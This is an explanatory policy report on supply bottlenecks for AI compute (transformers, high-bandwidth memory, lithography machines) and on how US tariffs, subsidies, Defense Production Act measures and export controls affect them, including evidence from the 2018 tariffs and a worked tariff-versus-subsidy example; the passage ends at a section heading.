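# Targeted and broad trade tools for bottlenecks in the AI supply chain: transformers, high-bandwidth memory and lithography

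## The three components and the tools governments use on them

AI companies need compute, meaning the chips, memory, servers and power used to train and run AI systems. Much of it is easy to buy, but a few components are harder to get because they are slow to make and come from few suppliers. Electrical transformers, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines are three of these. Each has a chokepoint in its supply chain, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can hold up every later stage.

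Governments try to influence where firms make these components and who can buy them. A broad tariff taxes imports of a whole class of goods, whoever makes them and whatever they are for. A targeted tool, such as a subsidy or an export control, applies to one component, firm or use. The choice between broad and targeted tools affects industry, national security and governance leverage, which is a government's ability to monitor, set conditions on, slow or stop AI developers' work by controlling something they need.

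A data center needs processors, memory and power, and the scarcest of them limits its capacity. If a developer has enough processors for 100 server halls, enough memory for 80 and enough transformers for 60, it can run only 60 halls, and doubling the memory would not add any. Lithography machines are used earlier, in the factories that make both the processors and the memory, so a shortage of them reduces the supply of chips later.

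Developers have some room to work around these limits. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes builders who respond to equipment shortages by being flexible and using technologies they once thought too unwieldy. Better software also lets a company do more with the chips it already has, though it doesn't give the company more chips. The Chinese startup DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have matched ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips, where ChatGPT had reportedly taken 10,000 advanced ones.

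### Transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of an electric current. It has two coils of copper or aluminum wire wrapped around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other coil. The ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of voltages. Wires lose power as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much. Utilities therefore use transformers to raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it again near the customer.

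Large power transformers serve power plants, transmission lines and very large users such as data centers. They are about the size of a two-story house, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026), and engineers design each one for a specific site. According to Pereira's US Department of Energy slides, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026), manufacturers build only about 1.3 units per design. That leaves little scope for assembly lines or for keeping spares in stock. Distribution transformers, which lower the voltage near the customer, are smaller and more standardized, though Pereira still counts over 80,000 configurations.

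A finished data center cannot draw power from the grid without a transformer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimate that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the coming US shortfall in grid equipment, as *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported in November.

The Department of Energy identified 34 manufacturers in the US market for distribution transformers, the smaller type, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). Far fewer companies make large power transformers in the US, and imports fill the gap. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports made up 80% of the US supply of power transformers and 50% of the supply of distribution transformers in 2025. Another firm had estimated the import share for distribution transformers at 25% to 30% in 2023. Mexico alone supplied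 39% of high-voltage transformer imports in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie data reported by Manufacturing Dive.

Core steel is the tightest constraint on transformer supply. Most transformer cores use grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES), an alloy with special magnetic properties, and only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cleveland-Cliffs supplies 95% of the steel for cores made in the United States, and US assemblers of distribution transformers import between half and three-quarters of their cores ready-made. GOES is more a national chokepoint than a global one because South Korea, China, Russia and the European Union all have producers. US buyers' access to the steel therefore depends partly on US trade policy.

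A 2024 industry report estimated that it would take three to five years to open enough new distribution-transformer plants to ease supply. Suppliers told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the size of their existing factories and the need to hire and train workers held them back.

Published estimates of the wait for a large transformer range from two to four years. Tuddenham gives more than two years, Fortune says orders can take more than three, and pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at as long as four. The longer figures describe the worst cases. The most careful averages come from a Wood Mackenzie survey of the second quarter of 2025, which found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the generator step-up units that connect power plants to the grid. Articles in 2026 still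 repeat those numbers, so those articles are a poor guide to whether the wait has since grown or shrunk. Distribution transformers are easier to get, and one consultancy put the wait for them at 30 weeks by mid-2025.

The size of the transformer shortage is disputed. Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% deficit in power transformers for 2025. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect shortages to begin as early as 2027 and reach almost 15% of transformer demand over the next four years if electricity demand stays high. They find that supply would be sufficient if electricity demand grew modestly. Patrick Tarver, a broker at Bolt Electrical, denies that there is any shortage and told Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that he could deliver a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months. Tarver sells transformers and counts delivery time only from when the buyer approves the engineering drawings,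 so his figure is not directly comparable with the surveys. But it suggests that some utilities wait longer than necessary because they buy only from suppliers they already know.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap. Manufacturers stack chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack and place it right beside the processor. The short distance and many parallel connections let data move quickly. The leading AI processors each carry several stacks, and a processor designed for HBM is useless without it. A shortage of HBM therefore limits the number of finished AI processors even when the factories that make the processors have spare capacity.

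Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Their ranking can change quickly. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026, in Korean) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, so the figures are rough.

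A new memory factory generally takes two years or more to go from groundbreaking to volume output. Even then, customers have to approve each new generation of HBM before they buy it. SK Hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4, the current generation, and the research firm TrendForce found that the delay in customer approval pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix meanwhile moved some of its HBM4 capacity to ordinary DRAM, the memory in servers, laptops and phones, which competes with HBM for the same production lines.

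The HBM shortage is visible in contracts and prices, but it has no published queue like the one for transformers. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). TrendForce expects contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Prices would probably rise faster if long-term agreements didn't cap them on about half of all purchases.

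### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The chipmaker coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, the machine projects a pattern onto it, and chemical steps then carve the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this layer by layer until the circuits are complete. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that one chip in the iPhone 13 holds fifteen billion transistors. No method other than lithography makes features that small in such numbers.

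The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers or longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers and print much finer lines in a single exposure. A chipmaker can print finer lines with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but this adds steps and causes more defects. This difference is important for export controls.

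Supply is more concentrated in lithography than anywhere else in the chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and its only significant competitors in DUV outside China are the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Bradford and her co-authors see ASML as a source of great European leverage over semiconductor supply chains.

ASML cannot expand production quickly unless its suppliers do too, because its machines need specialized parts, including EUV mirrors that it buys from one German company, Zeiss. Buyers have typically waited a year or more for an EUV machine. Current waits are harder to estimate than those for transformers, because a few customers order directly from one supplier and no outside survey reports an average. When a machine is late, the chipmaker loses output that the machine would have produced over many years, and AI developers are affected only when those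 chips fail to arrive.

### The tools

Broad tariffs are the least targeted of the tools. The main US version is imposed under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security. President Trump has used it to raise duties on steel, aluminum, copper, semiconductors and many other goods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. In August 2025 the US extended the 50% metals tariff to derivative products, including transformer cores, which are taxed because they contain the metal. The rates have since become less uniform, and with enough exceptions a broad tariff begins to resemble a targeted tool. Commodity steel and aluminum are still taxed at 50%, but since the changes of April 2026 the rate has been 15% for power grid components, until 2028, and 25% for British steel.

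Governments use subsidies and tax credits to pay firms to build factories or produce goods. In the US, the 48C tax credit is awarded competitively to manufacturing projects, and several transformer makers have said they will use it. Another credit, 45X, pays producers 10% of the cost of making certain electrical equipment, and two bills in Congress would extend it to distribution transformers. Unlike a credit for building a factory, a production credit depends on how much the factory makes. Governments can also promise to buy goods. The Congressional Research Service describes a "virtual reserve" in which the government sets a quota of transformers and buys any that the market does not.

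The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the US president put orders first in line, fund production and demand information from industry. Funding can include grants, loans and purchase commitments, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 the Trump administration extended the power over contract priorities to the Department of Energy for energy needs, and in April it declared grid equipment eligible for funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. President Biden had made a similar declaration about transformers in June 2022. A priority order can move a buyer up the queue for transformers, but it does not by itself increase the supply.

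Export controls ban the sale of a good or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the rules also covered goods made outside the United States. Bradford and her co-authors argue that a country's choice of tool depends heavily on its institutions. They expect the United States to keep favoring export controls, which the executive branch can issue largely on its own, over large-scale industrial policy, and China to rely on state-led investment. If they are right, governments often pick the tool their institutions make easiest to use, which may not suit the component.

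### Two aims that are easy to confuse

Governments use these tools to raise output at home or among allies and to hold down a rival's output. Bradford and her co-authors find that the United States, China and the European Union each pursue both goals at once, and officials often justify both as supply-chain security. But a policy can achieve one goal without achieving the other. A subsidy that doubles American memory production does not reduce Chinese production. An export control that keeps EUV machines out of China does not give a factory in Arizona more machines, except perhaps by freeing a place in ASML's order book.

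The two aims can also conflict. Equipment makers fund research and new capacity partly from sales to the rival, so an effective export control may reduce that funding and slow expansion in allied countries. The control also gives the rival a reason to build its own industry. Bradford and her co-authors describe China's drive for self-sufficiency as a response to American measures it sees as containment.

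A tariff can also succeed in raising output at home without raising the alliance's total output, for example by moving a factory from Ontario to Ohio. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the metals tariffs hit American allies hard, because China ships little steel or aluminum directly to the United States. Canada was the top foreign supplier of both metals in 2024 and has lost share since.

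### What counts as moving production

When politicians and companies say that a policy "moved production", they can mean that a company has announced a plant, begun to build one, or started shipping units from it. Only shipped units relieve a shortage. In September 2026, Walton (2026) reported Hitachi's plans for a plant in Mississippi in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*. Siemens Energy is further along and is building a $150 million factory for large power transformers in North Carolina, with production due to start in early 2027.

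Sales revenue can overstate a policy's effect on memory production because it also rises with prices. SK Hynix's total revenue in the third quarter was 328% higher than a year before, and a good part of that increase came from higher prices. Stacks or bits of memory delivered are better measures of output.

The harder part of the test is comparing output with what companies would have made in response to demand alone, because only the excess is additional production. Suppose a subsidy helps a company open a factory in 2028 that makes 100 transformers a year. If the company would have built it in 2029 anyway, the subsidy adds only one year's output, or 100 transformers. It adds even fewer if the factory hires winders from a competitor and buys scarce GOES that the competitor would have used, because some of the 100 then replace transformers the competitor no longer makes.

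Demand has been strong enough to explain much of the expansion in capacity. Since 2019 US demand for generator step-up transformers has risen 274% and the price of power transformers 77%, according to Power Magazine. Hitachi Energy is spending CA$270 million to nearly triple its output of large power transformers at a plant in Quebec, which is outside the US tariff barrier, so tariff protection for US factories does not explain that investment. SK Hynix, with an 80% operating margin, has little need of a subsidy to want more capacity, though a subsidy might change where it builds. The best available evidence on additional production comes from comparing countries, goods that a tariff does and does not cover, and the years before and after a policy, but none of these comparisons is conclusive.

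Judging export controls requires comparing a rival's actual output with what it would have produced if it could have bought freely. Huawei unveiled a seven-nanometer chip in 2023, less than a year after the United States imposed its controls. The controls therefore did not stop Chinese firms from making such chips, but it is unclear how many more, or how much better, chips those firms would have made with EUV machines. The Huawei chip alone therefore does not support some observers' conclusion that the controls had failed.

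Pledges are weak evidence for any of this because they are easy to make, and companies have good reason to publicize them when a government is offering tax credits or tariff exemptions. A pledge may also repackage a plan the company already had. Power Magazine counts nearly $2 billion in commitments to new or expanded transformer capacity since 2023, a total that includes decisions made both before and after the 2025 tariffs. Companies can also delay or shrink a project if demand falls, and current demand may be overstated. Analysts quoted in The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* caution that some buyers book the same capacity with several suppliers at once. When those buyers cancel the duplicates, some of the planned factories may no longer be needed.

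The same caution applies to governments' own announcements. Two months after President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense in 2022, Congress provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act (DPA). By April 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence that any of the money had gone to transformers. The Department of Energy's latest offer, dated October 30, 2026, is for over $230 million to strengthen the grid supply chain (*Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity*, 2026), but firms still have to apply for it.

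## The case for broad tariffs

Supporters of broad tariffs argue that because foreign chipmakers depend on the large American market, the government can charge them for access and waive the charge for companies that build in the United States. The country consumes roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the tariff proclamation President Trump signed in January. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the policy on CNBC in September as "if you build here, you don't pay", according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). His model is pharmaceuticals, where the administration gave tariff relief to companies that made their new drugs in the United States and accepted its pricing terms.

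The argument for broad tariffs is that importers can avoid a narrow one by buying foreign goods that contain the taxed material. Suppose a transformer core costs $1,000 to make, of which $600 is steel. If a 50% tariff on steel raises the American price of steel by the full 50%, the core costs $1,300 to make in Ohio, while a core made in Mexico still enters the country at $1,000. Buyers then import the core, and the American steelmaker loses a customer. Steelmakers complained about this for years before the metals tariffs covered derivative products. But taxing the core moves the problem to the finished transformer, so the same argument requires extending the tariff further down the chain. It also applies to chips, because many of them reach American buyers inside servers, laptops and phones. A duty on loose chips alone would mainly hurt the companies that assemble those goods in the United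 States.

Supporters also point out that tariffs raise money while subsidies spend it. But a tariff raises money only when companies pay it, and a company that earns an exemption by building in the United States pays nothing. The better a tariff works at moving factories, the less it raises. For each import, the government has to choose between collecting the duty and waiving it in exchange for a factory.

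Lutnick's approach relies mostly on trading tariff relief for investment. A government that threatens a tariff on a whole class of goods can offer exemptions to every country and company that sells them, and it may never have to impose the tariff if enough of them agree to invest. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the plan as a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, although Lutnick calls it "targeted". Both descriptions are fair, because the threat is broad but the government would decide company by company who pays.

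### How a Section 232 action works

Section 232 suits this kind of bargaining because it gives the president wide discretion. Congress does not vote on the tariff, and the law sets no maximum rate or end date.

The Commerce Department opens an investigation on its own initiative or at the request of another department or a company. It consults the Defense Department and has 270 days to report to the president on whether imports threaten national security. By law, officials must consider the country's economic welfare in that judgment, which makes a finding of a threat fairly easy to reach. The president then has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The options include duties, quotas and negotiations with exporting countries. If negotiations produce no agreement within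 180 days, the president may take other measures. After that, the president needs only a new proclamation to change the rate, add products or exempt a country.

The chip investigation began in April 2025, according to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Commerce sent its report to the president on December 22. Trump signed the proclamation on January 14, 2026, and customs officers began collecting the duty the next day. Commerce did not release the report with the proclamation, although the law requires it to publish a version eventually. Companies therefore learned the department's conclusions without seeing its evidence.

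### The chip tariff of January 2026

Commerce found that imports of chips, chipmaking equipment and goods containing chips posed a threat. It singled out advanced lithography and etching tools as equipment the United States cannot make in sufficient quantity. That finding would have allowed Trump to tax almost all electronics imports, but he adopted a two-phase plan instead. The first phase put a 25% duty on what the proclamation calls "a very narrow category of semiconductors." In the second, "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of goods might follow once trade negotiations had ended, and companies that invest in American chip production could offset some of what they owe.

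The first-phase duty applies only to goods that fall under three customs headings and meet set technical parameters (Willson International, *Section 232 Import Duties*). The headings cover data processing machines and their parts, and the parameters limit the duty to logic chips within certain bands of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In practice, the duty covers AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It does not cover lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

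The duty does not apply to chips for US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer or industrial products outside data centers, or the public sector. The commerce secretary may also exempt any other use that strengthens the American supply chain. Since accelerators go mostly into data centers, these exemptions left little to tax except chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries, including China.

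*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 while paying little or no duty. A 25% tariff on all of them would have raised nearly $36 billion if companies had still imported as much. The government gave up that money because it wanted the data centers more. That was probably sensible, but the current semiconductor tariff has therefore raised little revenue and put little direct pressure on companies to move factories, so supporters have to base their case on the wider tariff that might come.

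### The agreement with Taiwan

The best evidence for that threat is the agreement that Commerce announced with Taiwan on January 15, the day after the proclamation. According to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026), Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of semiconductors, energy and AI, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, the United States capped its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The guarantees differ from the direct investment because they only promise to repay lenders if borrowers fail, so they fund nothing unless companies want to borrow and build.

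The agreement also set a formula for future chip duties. While a Taiwanese company builds an approved plant in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free. Once the plant is complete, it may import up to 1.5 times the completed capacity duty-free, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month duty-free during construction and 15,000 afterwards.

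This design is cleverer than a flat tariff because it ties relief to physical capacity. Oddly, though, the allowance falls by two-fifths on the day the plant is finished. A company can avoid the drop by starting another plant, which is presumably the intention, or by building slowly, which the approval of construction periods might not prevent. The allowance is also worth nothing unless the company would otherwise owe a duty. As long as chips for US data centers enter free, a company like TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors, gains little from it on its AI business.

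### The wider tariff, from July to December

The proclamation gave Commerce until July 1, 2026 to report on the market for data-center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan found in late August that no report had appeared. On August 27 Politico reported that the administration was working on a second phase that would extend duties to products built with chips, including laptops, game consoles and data-center servers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* summarizes Politico's article, which relied on eight unnamed sources. Four of them said that Lutnick favored a duty-free quota for each company, based on the production it had committed to in the United States. Commerce officials had also indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over.

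Lutnick confirmed the outline a week later. South Korea's presidential office replied that nobody had settled the details, according to Yonhap's *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026). The data-center exemption was still under review by late October, the technology trade group CCIA complained in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, whose members buy many servers, wants the government to keep the exemption and extend it to sites below 100 megawatts, which it says do not currently qualify.

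In early December the wider tariff was still only a threat. At the groundbreaking for a TSMC plant in Phoenix on December 4, Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). The US Trade Representative has separately proposed duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, citing the concentration of the memory industry in two Korean companies. However, the proposal excludes goods already under Section 232, including semiconductors, according to 안 (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

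Trump spoke of a 100% tariff on chips in August 2025, so the threatened rate has tripled in sixteen months, while the tariff in force has stayed at 25% with most buyers exempt. Supporters can answer that the threat doesn't need to be carried out if it brings in investment. But chipmakers may have concluded that the administration will not tax the servers its AI policy depends on. Both readings fit the record, and the only way to choose between them is to look at the investment figures.

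### How much of the investment the tariffs explain

TSMC's campus in Arizona is the largest case and the one officials cite most. The company chose the site in 2020 and committed $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). By April 2024 it had raised the commitment to $65 billion, in a deal that included a federal subsidy. It raised the figure to $165 billion in March 2025, when Trump was back in office and threatening to tax Taiwanese chips, and to $265 billion in July 2026 (Zafar, 2026, *TSMC Stacks its US Pledge to $265 Billion Amidst AI Chip Demand*).

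About a quarter of TSMC's pledge predates the second Trump administration and its tariffs. The other $200 billion came later, and the tariff threat may well have helped to bring it. But demand for AI processors also exceeded what TSMC could make during those months, and the company was expanding in Taiwan too, where American tariffs gave it no reason to build. Demand can explain why TSMC is building so much, but the tariff threat better explains why so much of the construction is in Arizona, where its costs are higher. It is unclear how much of the $200 billion is due to each.

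Output lags far behind the pledges. The first Arizona plant started volume production in late 2024, more than four years after TSMC announced it, so its output is not a result of the 2025 and 2026 tariffs. The December ceremony marked the start of work on the fifth phase of a campus that will eventually hold 12 chip fabrication and packaging plants. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) reports 12,000 to 15,000 workers on the new south campus, but a plant begun now will not relieve any shortage before the end of the decade.

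The same ceremony showed how loosely officials count investments. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump announced that the company's total had reached $365 billion. TSMC then told reporters that Wei had meant the $100 billion it had disclosed in July, and that its investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion. Anyone who uses that figure when adding up the investments won by tariffs will count $100 billion twice.

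Companies can also abandon their investment pledges. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, has dropped a $45 billion plan for two memory plants in New York, after SK Hynix failed to get American licences to ship equipment to its factory in China. In that case, export licensing prevented investment that other American trade policies were meant to attract.

Lutnick said on December 6 that American-made chips would come to cover half of domestic consumption, up from below 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). The proclamation puts the starting share at about 10%. Lutnick may have been referring to a narrower class of chips, such as the most advanced ones, but checking the promise later will require knowing which share he meant.

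### What the 2018 tariffs did

Nobody has yet imposed a broad chip tariff, so the closest evidence comes from the tariffs of Trump's first term. The washing-machine tariff is the most favorable case for supporters. *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (2020), by Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot, compares the retail prices of washers with those of other large appliances before and after each change in duty.

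The United States put duties on washers from South Korea in 2012 and from China in 2016. Neither raised prices much, because Samsung and LG moved production to another country each time, ending up in Thailand and Vietnam. The 2018 tariff applied to nearly every country, so the companies could avoid it only by moving production to the United States. Samsung opened a washer plant in South Carolina, and LG opened one in Tennessee. This is almost exactly what supporters of broad tariffs say happens with narrow duties, although the earlier duties failed because they covered too few countries.

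The washer tariff raised washer prices by nearly 12% for American shoppers. Dryer prices rose as much, even though the tariff did not cover dryers, because stores sell the two as a pair. Flaaen and his co-authors estimate that the tariff cost consumers about $1.5 billion a year, while it raised $82 million in revenue and created about 1,800 jobs, at a cost of over $800,000 per job per year. Some of those jobs might have come anyway, since Samsung and LG both announced their plants in 2017, before the tariff took effect. Supporters would credit the threat of a tariff for those announcements, which is consistent with the timing.

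Steel is a closer comparison to the AI supply chain because other manufacturers buy it as an input. In March 2018 Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum. *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries* (2023), a report by the US International Trade Commission, estimated that the steel tariff cut imports of the affected products by 24% and raised the average US steel price by 2.4% and US steel output by 1.9%. It also estimated that higher costs reduced output in industries that use steel and aluminum by about $3.4 billion a year, more than the two metals industries gained.

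The effect on jobs was similar. In *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018–2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (2019), Flaaen and Justin Pierce, both economists at the Federal Reserve, compared manufacturing industries that were more and less exposed to the tariffs. Compared with a lightly exposed industry, a heavily exposed one gained 0.3% in employment from protection against imports, but lost 1.1% to higher input costs and 0.7% to foreign retaliation. The study covers all the tariffs of those years, including those on Chinese goods, so steel accounts for only part of the loss. Because it measures differences between industries, it would not detect a change that affected all of manufacturing equally.

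Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in *Who's Paying for the US Tariffs?* (2020) that American companies and consumers bore almost the whole cost of the 2018 tariffs, but that foreign steelmakers absorbed part of the steel tariff by cutting their prices substantially. Steel was in surplus around the world, and foreign mills needed customers. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and large transformers have more orders than they can fill, so tariffs may not push them to cut prices in the same way.

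Steelmakers prefer to judge the tariffs by investment. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, reported in 2021 that after the tariffs, they had announced plans worth over $15.7 billion that would create at least 3,200 jobs. Two of the planned mills, Nucor's in Kentucky and Steel Dynamics' in Texas, started up in 2022. But in 2021 U.S. Steel cancelled an upgrade near Pittsburgh worth more than $1 billion, two years after announcing it. National output changed little, as new mills largely replaced old ones. The country made about 82 million tonnes of crude steel in 2017, 88 million in 2019 and about 80 million in 2024, according to the World Steel Association.

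### Whether those tariffs were too narrow or too easy to reverse

Supporters reply that the 2018 steel tariff was not a fair test of broad tariffs. South Korea soon accepted a quota instead, the United States exempted Canada and Mexico in 2019, and Commerce granted thousands of product exclusions. The tariff also didn't cover most imported goods made from steel, so American manufacturers paid more for their metal while their foreign competitors did not. A broader tariff would have protected those manufacturers too.

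This argument answers part of the Trade Commission's result. A tariff on imported steel goods helps a company that sells at home. But it doesn't help the company's exports, which still contain expensive steel, and it passes the cost to the next buyer down the chain, which for transformers is a utility or a data center.

The current metals tariff is a better test of a broad tariff, since it covers derivative products as well as the metals themselves. Steel imports have fallen in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but that does not show that American production has risen. The government has already scaled the tariff back. In April 2026 it dropped the duty on hundreds of products containing less than 15% steel and aluminum, and it taxes goods made with American metal at only 10%.

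The objection that tariffs can be reversed is harder to dismiss. A factory takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so its owner cares what the tariff will be in 2035. Trump changed the metals tariffs at least five times between February 2025 and June 2026, most recently in the Federal Register's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026). JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) records that in May a court declared a different tariff, the 10% duty under Section 122, unlawful. The memory-packaging plant that SK Hynix is building in Indiana is due to start mass production in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends in January.

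The washing-machine plants are a partial counterexample, because Samsung and LG built them even though the tariff had an expiry date from the start. But each plant cost only a few hundred million dollars, which a company can recover in a few years of good sales, while an advanced chip plant costs tens of billions. Congress would have to write a tariff into law to make it durable enough for an investment of that size, and the president could then no longer waive it for a company that promises to build. Lutnick's version of the policy depends on the president being able to waive the tariff, so it cannot offer investors much certainty about the tariff itself.

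## The case for subsidies and Defense Production Act funding

Subsidies can give investors more certainty than tariffs, because the government can pay out the money while a plant is being built or soon after it opens. A company that has received a grant and met its terms keeps the money whatever the next president does. Supporters also make the more general economic argument that a policy should act directly on the problem the government wants to fix.

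### The targeting principle

Economists call this the targeting principle, and it comes from a 1963 article by Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami. For any fault in the domestic economy that keeps an industry too small, there is a domestic policy that corrects it more efficiently than a tariff would, according to Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati*. Many economists at the time thought a tariff was a good answer to such faults, and Panagariya (2006), in *Bhagwati and Ramaswami*, credits the article with proving them wrong.

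A tariff lets domestic producers charge more, which encourages them to make more, but it also makes buyers pay more, which encourages them to buy less. If the problem is too little domestic output, only the higher return to producers helps. A production subsidy raises that return without changing the price buyers pay.

To apply the principle, a government has to know why output is too low. Utilities, for example, might order more spare transformers if they could recover the cost, but the Congressional Research Service points out that some regulators don't let them charge customers for equipment that is not in use. The direct remedy is to change that rule. Manufacturers who fear that demand will fade need a guaranteed buyer more than they need help paying for a factory. If a government mainly wants to import less, even if that makes supply tighter, a tariff is the direct policy.

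### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that American buyers need 100 large transformers a year at $5 million each and import 80 of them. A 15% tariff adds $750,000 to the price of each imported transformer, and domestic makers can raise their prices by as much. The higher price eventually leads domestic makers to produce 10 more units a year, so buyers get 30 at home and 70 from abroad. Buyers then pay $75 million more a year, of which domestic makers receive $22.5 million and the Treasury collects $52.5 million.

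A 15% subsidy gives domestic makers the same $5.75 million per transformer, so it should bring the same 10 extra units. It costs taxpayers $22.5 million a year, and buyers still pay $5 million each.

This comparison makes the subsidy look somewhat better than it is. Most of the $75 million stays in the country, moving from buyers to the Treasury and domestic producers. The country loses the extra cost of making 10 transformers at home that foreign factories make more cheaply. If that extra cost ranges evenly from zero to $750,000 a unit, the loss is $3.75 million a year under either policy.

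The tariff does more harm once buyers respond to the higher price. If they buy 95 transformers instead of 100, the country makes 10 more and imports 15 fewer, so a policy meant to secure supply leaves five projects without a transformer. Developers of large data centers probably wouldn't cancel a project over $750,000, but a small utility with a fixed budget might put off a purchase.

Construction time makes a bigger difference. If no new plant can open for three years, domestic output stays at 20 units. The tariff still costs buyers $225 million over those years without getting them any more transformers, and $45 million of that goes to domestic producers for units they would have sold anyway. A subsidy on all domestic output would also waste $45 million, this time from taxpayers. If the government instead paid only for units from new capacity, it would spend nothing until the plants opened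 and $7.5 million a year after that. It could also announce a tariff now and start collecting it in three years, but investors would have to trust that it would take effect.

The example also assumes that the subsidy causes all 10 extra units to be produced. If rising demand would have led to six of them anyway, the full subsidy adds only four, at $5.6 million each, more than the price of a transformer. Restricting the subsidy to new capacity lowers the cost to about $1.9 million per additional unit.

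Some of the theory's assumptions favor the subsidy. As Panagariya notes, Bhagwati and Ramaswami's result is for a small open economy, one that buys too little to affect world prices. The United States buys enough to affect them. After 2018, foreign steelmakers cut their prices and so paid part of the tariff. The example also ignores the harm done by the taxes that pay for a subsidy. If raising a dollar costs the economy an extra 30 cents in discouraged work and investment, the $22.5 million subsidy costs another $6.75 million, while the tariff revenue could replace other taxes. A government short of money can therefore reasonably prefer the tariff, provided that buyers don't cut their orders much.

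### How manufacturing tax credits work

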